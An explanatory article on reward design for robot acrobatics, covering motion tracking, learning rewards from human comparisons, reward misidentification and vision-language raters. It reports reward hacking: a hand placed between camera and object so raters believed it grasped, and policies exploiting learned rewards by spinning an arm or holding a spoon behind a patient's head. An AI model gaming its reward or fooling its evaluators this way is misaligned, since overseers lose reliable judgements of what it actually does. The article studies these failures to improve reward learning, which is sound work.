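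Early work on real humanoids usually needed separate tuning for each movement. Liao, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *BeyondMimic*, trained a humanoid to perform aerial cartwheels, spin kicks, flip kicks and sprints using one set-up with shared settings. This fits the helicopter group's finding that the details of the reward matter less when the target path is good. Other researchers have since reused a tracking reward from BeyondMimic in *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026), which learns acrobatic movements from video.

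Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXtreme*, went further and put many acrobatic movements into a single policy. They trained a separate expert policy on each movement and then trained one large network to reproduce what the experts did. On a real Unitree G1, the policy gave these results:

| Type of movement | Movements | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips | 7 | 55 | 96% |
| Handsprings | 5 | 35 | 89% |
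| Acrobatics | 4 | 15 | 80% |
| Breakdancing | 5 | 22 | 86% |
| Martial arts | 3 | 30 | 93% |
| All | 24 | 157 | 91% |

An attempt counted as a success if the robot finished the movement without a person intervening or a safety system stopping it, so the figures don't measure how closely the robot matched the recording. Even so, 53 successful flips in 55 attempts on a real robot is far more than any of the handwritten backflip rewards has demonstrated.

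Recordings have also become easier to obtain. In *MoViC* (2026), a real humanoid copies the movements of a person filmed by an ordinary camera, with no tracking device on the person's body. The researchers tested the method on a fast dance and used it to control the robot remotely while it handled objects.

### Where tracking falls short

A tracking reward is still a fixed reward, and it measures resemblance to a recording, which can differ from what the designer wants. A robot that could land more safely by bending its knees further than the human performer would lose reward for doing so. The total reward can also hide a serious failure. In a 1.75-second clip, a character that tracks perfectly until it crashes at 1.28 seconds earns about 73% of the maximum, the same as one that completes the flip with small errors throughout.

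A recording of a person's movements also contains no information about what a robot's motors can withstand. Wang and colleagues found that their policy performed flips unreliably on the real G1 until they added realistic motor limits to the simulator. The most demanding acrobatic landings needed another handwritten term, a penalty on hard braking by the knee motors, because the sudden load could trigger the robot's electrical protection. This penalty applies only above a threshold, so the robot can still cushion an ordinary landing, whereas OpenAI's backflip formula discouraged soft landings.

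If a robot slips as it takes off, the recording it is tracking still contains the flip. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) notes that tracking methods do not determine what a robot should do once the movement becomes impossible. Research on falling covers how to protect a robot that has lost control, but not the case where it can no longer finish the flip and could still land on its feet. The paper treats this as a separate decision, made outside the tracking policy.

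Following a path also suits only tasks in which good behaviour looks much the same every time. Abbeel and Ng rejected it for driving because the traffic is always different. Inferred weights can be more useful there, since the robot can apply them to situations that nobody demonstrated. In an example from Ge's slides, researchers showed a four-legged robot how to cross one piece of rough ground, inferred the weights of 25 features, and used them to plan routes over other terrain. The drawback is that inferred rewards are ambiguous, whereas a recorded path leaves little doubt about what the robot should do while conditions stay the same.

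Finally, someone has to be able to demonstrate the task. The Stanford pilot had the advantage of demonstrating on the same helicopter that had to repeat the flights. A person's movements have to be adapted to a robot with different proportions, which may not be physically able to perform the result. Some robots can also do things that no person can. In August 2026, Yicai Global's *Unitree's 'Superman' Robot Smashes Human Record for Standing Vertical Jump* reported that a humanoid had jumped two metres from a standing start, about 30 centimetres above the human record.

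When there is no recording to copy, an animator can sometimes supply the motion. Peng and colleagues had no motion capture for their simulated dinosaur and dragon, so they used hand-animated walks, and both characters learned to follow them almost perfectly. But an animator drawing a backflip has to guess what the body can do, which was also the problem with specifying the helicopter's path by hand. The Hopper has one leg and no arms, so it has no human counterpart to record. A person can still watch two of its attempts and say which looks more like a backflip, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used these comparisons.

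## Learning a backflip from human comparisons

An untrained Hopper twitches and falls over without doing anything much like a backflip, but a person can still say which of two falls looks more like the start of one. Christiano and colleagues built their method on such comparisons, partly because they found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them. A program turns the comparisons into a reward, and the robot trains on that reward while the person keeps comparing clips.

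### From a choice to a reward

The method trains two neural networks side by side. One is the policy. The other is the reward model, which takes the robot's observations and action at one moment and returns a number. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy controls the simulated robot, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more from the reward model.
2. The program takes pairs of short clips from the robot's behaviour and shows them to a person, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
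3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The clips lasted 1 to 2 seconds, with 1.5-second clips in the robot tasks. When clips were very short, people needed a while to understand what they were seeing. The researchers therefore used the shortest length at which viewing time grew in proportion to clip length. People took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer.

To learn from a choice, the program needs a rule that connects the reward model's numbers to what people choose. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. Let S_A and S_B be the sums of the model's rewards over clips A and B. Then

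probability of preferring A = exp(S_A) / (exp(S_A) + exp(S_B))

The probability depends only on the difference between the sums. It is 50 percent when the sums are equal, 73 percent when the difference is 1, and 95 percent when the difference is 3. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other.

Suppose in clip A the Hopper leaves the floor and starts to tip backwards, while in clip B it only hops. The reward model gives A a total of 2 and B a total of 1, so the formula gives A a 73.1 percent chance of being preferred. Christiano and colleagues allow for mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten is random. This changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.731 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 70.8 percent.

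The loss measures how badly the model predicted the answer:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the chosen clip)

The loss is −ln(0.708) = 0.35 if the person chooses A and −ln(0.292) = 1.23 if they choose B. Training changes the network to reduce the total loss, so a surprising answer usually moves the rewards further than an expected one. For a tie, the loss is the average of the two, here 0.79, which is lowest when both clips have the same total reward. The program discards pairs marked "can't tell".

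The allowance for mistakes matters most when the model is confident. If A leads by 10 and the person presses the wrong key, the loss is 10 under the plain formula but only 3 with the allowance, so a single mistake distorts the reward less.

The program trains three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, then puts their outputs on the same scale and averages them. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, it draws ten times as many as it needs and keeps those where the models' predictions differ most. A pair with predictions of 90, 50 and 10 percent is more likely to reach the person than one with 60, 55 and 50 percent.

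In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons show an untrained policy. The rest are collected during training, at a rate that has fallen by half after two million steps.

The formula assumes that people add up the merits of each moment in a clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers whether they instead judge a clip by its regret, or how far the robot's actions fell short of the best ones available. A Hopper that has just taken off well may look better than one that has turned halfway over and is about to land on its head, although the second has completed more of the flip. The paper calls the summed-reward formula a poor description of human preferences, but notes that it tends to work well in practice.

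The shaping theorem suggests one reason. If people judge by regret, the network learns roughly how much worse each action is than the best one. A designer would get the same quantity by shaping the true reward with the optimal value function. Using it as the reward by mistake can therefore still lead to the right policy, and perhaps faster.

### What the Hopper learned

The Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI, the policy meanwhile accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Each comparison showed two 1.5-second clips, for a total of 45 minutes of video, so the person saw at most about one percent of what the robot did.

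A viewer who sees one Hopper land on its foot and another on its back will choose the first, and the reward model can learn from that choice without anyone having to describe a landing. The handwritten formula, which took two hours to write, had no term for landing.

The researchers gave the backflip feedback themselves. They knew what they wanted and how the algorithm would use their answers, so someone new to the method might need more time. They also showed the result on video without reporting how often the flip succeeded. They used the same method, with 800 of their own comparisons, to teach the simulated Half-Cheetah to move forward on one leg.

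The researchers also ran a more systematic test on eight standard robot tasks, with outside contractors giving most of the human answers. They hid the true reward during training and used it only to score the result. With 700 human answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though training was less stable. For comparison, a program generated synthetic answers by comparing the true rewards of the two clips. Depending on the task, human answers were between half as efficient and fully as efficient as synthetic ones. With 1,400 synthetic answers, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for movements that usually lead to success. Each human result comes from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

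The contractors followed instructions rather than their own tastes. For the Hopper, they had to prefer the clip in which the robot's centre moved further to the right, and to break near-ties by its height. These instructions are already an objective, written in words instead of code, so the standard tasks show that comparisons can convey an objective someone has already worked out. The backflip better tests the harder case, in which the person can recognise the behaviour but has no formula for it.

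Human answers did significantly better than synthetic ones on one task, the four-legged Ant. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and to consider speed only if both robots were upright or neither was. This turned out to be useful reward shaping, and it helped more than the bonus for staying upright in the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues removed the effort penalty from these tasks because raters can't see torque. In a real robot, effort causes heat and wear, so the designer would have to add an effort penalty to the learned reward by hand or show raters the torque on screen.

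### When the questions stop

Christiano and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using 700 synthetic answers and averaging five runs on the robot tasks. Training the reward model to predict numerical scores worked much worse than training it on comparisons, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. Comparing single frames instead of clips also did much worse for the same number of answers. Choosing questions by disagreement was less clearly useful, and on some tasks did worse than choosing them at random.

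The change most relevant to fixed rewards was collecting all the answers at the beginning. The reward model then learned only from early behaviour and stayed the same while the policy kept learning. The policy did poorly because the model had captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't score any, so rallies repeated the same sequence of shots endlessly.

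Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) explain in *Learning through human feedback*, a post about the same work, that a policy keeps finding new situations after feedback stops. The reward model has to estimate their value, and its estimates may be too high. Suppose five unfamiliar movements are all worth 0, but the model estimates them at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The estimates are right on average, but training favours the movement estimated at 2, as it would any movement the model overrates.

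A reward model that nobody updates is a fixed reward, and a policy can exploit it just as the CoastRunners boat exploited the game's score. If the person keeps comparing clips during training, they can see the overrated movement and choose a different one, and the next update lowers the movement's reward. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training. The Pong rallies illustrate the problem, but they come from a game, and the robot experiments that stopped feedback early used synthetic answers.

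### A hand that only appeared to grasp

More answers don't help if the person misreads the clips. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It stopped its hand between the camera and the object, so the people judging the clips thought it was grasping the object.

In this case the reward model correctly predicted what the raters would approve, but the raters were rewarding the appearance of a grasp. More answers from the same view would have reinforced the same behaviour. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which fixed the problem without any change to the learning algorithm.

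Viewers approved equally of a real grasp and a hand that was merely in the right place on the screen, and the false grasp is probably easier to find by trial and error. A second camera or a contact sensor would distinguish the two. This kind of error is less likely with the Hopper because it moves in two dimensions and a side view shows its whole body, but a viewer could still miss a brief touch of the floor or a very hard landing.

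### Accurate predictions and bad behaviour

A designer might hope to catch a faulty reward model by testing it on comparisons it has not seen. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, show that this can fail badly. They took three simulated robot-arm tasks with known rewards and generated 52,326 comparisons for each. After fitting a reward model, they trained a policy on it and measured how often the policy succeeded:

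| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification, meaning that the learned reward predicts preferences well but a policy trained on it scores badly on the true reward. Poor training did not cause the low score. In the reaching task, the learned reward gave the bad policy about 45 points and the good one about 3, so the algorithm had found behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

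The bad reaching policy folded the arm and spun it very fast. In the training data, higher speeds had coincided with slightly higher rewards, so the model had learned a small bonus for speed. If the bonus were 0.01 per unit of speed and speeds in the data ranged from 0 to 5, the bonus would never exceed 0.05 and would rarely change which attempt the model prefers. But a policy that reached a speed of 200 would receive a bonus of 2 at every step. Testing on more data of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because no attempt in that data spins that fast.

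The feeding robot's reward model learned to reward a smaller signed distance to the patient's mouth, when it should have used the absolute distance. Almost every attempt in the data approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed distance meant a better attempt. But the signed distance is 10 at 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, 0 at the mouth and −20 at 20 centimetres behind it, so the model scored a spoon behind the patient's head above one in the patient's mouth.

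These faults have several causes, which Tien and colleagues varied separately. Removing measurements unrelated to the true reward, such as joint speeds, greatly improved performance on the reaching task. It did not help on the feeding task, where the true reward also used the misleading measurement. Larger reward models did not reliably do better, and sometimes did worse.

One simulated rater gave the wrong answer less than 3 percent of the time, but its errors led to far worse policies than perfect answers did. The reward models trained on its answers were still at least as accurate on test comparisons as those trained on perfect answers.

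Missing information was even more harmful. When the reward model for feeding could not observe the food, success fell from 97 percent to 4 percent, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy with the same observations succeeded 99 percent of the time when it trained on the true reward, so the failure came from the learned reward. The same problem could affect a backflip, because a reward model that can't observe the Hopper's foot contacts has to infer a clean landing from height, angles and speeds.

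The first of two remedies Tien and colleagues tried was a penalty for moving away from the situations in the reward model's data. They estimated the distance with another network, which they trained beforehand and then kept fixed, but the policy exploited that network too, and performance got even worse.

The second was continued feedback. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten attempts from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with older attempts, and updated both the reward model and the policy. The reward model still predicted preferences very accurately, but the policy did badly, so continued feedback does not guarantee a good policy.

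This is hard to reconcile with Christiano and colleagues' results, since reaching was one of the tasks on which they nearly matched the true reward with 700 answers. They compared short clips instead of whole attempts, averaged three reward models, dropped the effort penalty and collected most of the answers after training had begun. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. Tien and colleagues' results show that accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't prove a reward is safe to train on, but they don't show that learned rewards usually fail.

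Later work has concentrated on misleading patterns in the comparisons. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that should pick up a large box. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the answers could reflect a preference for either red or large boxes. More comparisons like these cannot separate the two explanations. Similarly, if every good backflip in the clips also carries the Hopper backwards, the reward model may learn to reward travelling backwards.

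Hwang and colleagues ask for a reason with each preference, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a direction in the space where the reward model represents movements, and training encourages the reward model to explain the preference by differences along that direction. One test swapped the colours of the boxes after training. Across this and similar tests, reward models trained with reasons were up to 1.5 times as accurate as those trained with other methods. The comparisons were synthetic, and people's own reasons might be vaguer or wrong.

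Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, instead choose the comparisons more carefully. Their method selects comparisons where the reward model is uncertain. It also uses transitivity, so if someone prefers A to B and B to C, the program can infer a preference for A over C without asking. They report that this reduces confusion between the real goal and features that merely accompany it. However, the program can only request comparisons of behaviour it has examples of, so if all the large boxes are red, somebody has to add a large blue one.

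### Later backflips

The backflip has become a common demonstration for this kind of method. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*, compared three ways of teaching it to the Hopper. One used a handwritten reward, apparently OpenAI's formula. Another used Christiano and colleagues' comparisons. In the third, a person rated how closely short clips of the robot matched a video of a backflip, on a scale from 1 to 5, and a network trained on these ratings supplied the reward. They scored all three robots with the handwritten reward and counted the flips in eight seconds:

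| Method | Human answers | Handwritten reward earned | Backflips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten reward | None | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| One video and ratings | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

This test is only weak evidence against comparisons. The comparison method had 350 answers instead of 900, and 200 of them were about random movements from before training. The video showed the robot that had trained on the handwritten reward, so the third method was copying a policy that already scored well. The table also reports only the best attempt for each method.

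The robot with the handwritten reward earned almost six times as much reward as the one that learned from the video, for the same number of flips. By the earlier arithmetic, two turns are worth roughly 2,200 points when the motor term averages zero. Much of the first robot's 19,860 points must therefore have come from something other than completed flips, such as driving the motors hard or rocking back and forth. Gandhi and colleagues don't say what it was, but the formula was clearly a poor way to count backflips.

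They also taught the Hopper from a YouTube video of a person, using 365 ratings. A human rater could judge which movements corresponded, although no program could match the person's joints to those of a one-legged robot. Ratings can therefore make a recording useful even when the robot's body is very unlike the performer's.

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, trained the Hopper to backflip using a learned model of its physics. They suggest that the method can teach movements for which a reward is difficult to write. However, a program made all the comparisons using the handwritten backflip reward, so the result is weaker evidence about human feedback than it appears. It shows that the robot can learn that reward from comparisons, and the paper illustrates this with one example flip.

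A double backflip is harder because the robot has to turn over twice in each jump. The Hopper's observations at one moment don't show how far it has turned since leaving the floor. A reward model that uses only the current observations therefore can't reliably distinguish a robot that should keep turning from one that should prepare to land.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, gave the reward model a memory of preceding steps, which it uses when assigning each reward. The model is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. It also learns how much weight to give each step, so the Bradley–Terry formula uses a weighted sum of rewards instead of a plain one. A fall can then outweigh a long stretch of ordinary movement. The Hopper learned double backflips from 300 human comparisons, collected in three rounds of 100. It did not learn the movement with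 a reward model that lacked memory.

The same paper gives a reason to be careful with synthetic answers. Kim and colleagues trained walking and hopping policies from recorded data, using answers from either a program or people (the researchers themselves). On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100, the average results on four sets of data were:

| Reward model | Program's answers | People's answers |
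|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| With memory | 80.1 | 83.7 |

Giving the reward model memory makes a large difference with human answers but seems to make none with synthetic ones. The program that produced the synthetic answers applied the task's reward formula, which looks at each moment separately, so a reward model without memory suited it well. People considered context. In a maze task, for example, they preferred an upright Ant to one that was closer to the goal but lying on its back, while the program ranked the closer one higher. Many studies in this field, including most of Tien and colleagues' experiments, rely on synthetic answers because they are cheap and repeatable. Such studies can test a learning algorithm, but they can miss problems that arise only with people.

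*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more feedback from each minute of human time. A program arranges clips into groups of similar movements. The person picks two groups and says which is closer to the goal, and the program turns that answer into several preferences between clips. Comparing a group of five with a group of eight yields eight pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. The researchers also tried all forty possible pairs, but the policies often got stuck on mediocre behaviour.

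The Hopper learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. That is about 30 preferences a minute, compared with at least 15 for the original backflip. The two counts don't measure the same thing, though, because one answer about a group produces several preferences. In a test, expert users gave 86.7 percent more preferences with groups than with pairs.

Kompatscher and colleagues also simulated a user's choices on six tasks. When the simulated user could look through the clips and choose which groups to compare, the final policies scored 69 percent higher on average than when it compared pairs of clips. However, this user chose groups by their true rewards, which a real person can only estimate by eye. In another version the program chose the groups, and its advantage over pairs was not statistically significant. That version produced more preferences than pairs did, and it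 did worse than pairs when the researchers limited both methods to the same number.

### Vision-language models as raters

When Christiano and colleagues did their Atari experiments, a day of computing cost about $25 and five hours of human answers about $36. Simulated robots now train much faster, so training can easily take less time than the hour a person spends watching clips. An attractive alternative is to have a vision-language model, a network that takes both images and text, compare the clips instead. The program can show it two clips, or frames from them, prompt it to pick the one that looks more like a backflip, and use the answers in the same formula. Some systems skip the comparison and have the model score the robot's progress directly.

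A model can also provide judgements throughout a long training run, which people are unlikely to do. But those judgements would have to be accurate for movements that the policy has found by searching for high scores. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual rewards for robots, cites evidence from 2025 that a reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is an imperfect guide to how a policy trained on it will behave. Tien and colleagues had already found that reward models that take joint angles and speeds as input can have low prediction error and still produce poor policies, so replacing those measurements with images does not remove the problem.

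In 2026, researchers introduced RoboReward and Robometer, two reward models meant to work across many robots and tasks. A designer teaching a new movement could start from such a model instead of an untrained network. But high accuracy on the tasks these models were built for would be weak evidence of accuracy on a new one, especially a movement as unusual as a one-legged backflip.

The mistakes of a vision-language model may also be harder to average out than those of people. Christiano and colleagues allow for error by assuming that one answer in ten is random, and random mistakes tend to cancel over many comparisons. But if a model consistently mistakes a roll along the floor for a flip, those errors all push the reward in the same direction. In the October 2026 comparison of reward-design methods, the vision model was least reliable at telling good policies from very good ones, which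 a rater has to do late in training.

*CriticHack* lists several ways of correcting visual rewards. One uses several reward models and acts cautiously where they disagree, extending the ensemble that Christiano and colleagues used. Another adapts the reward model using examples of failure. A third compares the robot's progress with a reference and relies on the match only when confidence is high. None of these can recover something the camera does not show. A model given the original camera view of the grasping robot would have the same ambiguous picture as the human raters, and would also need the white lines or a second view.
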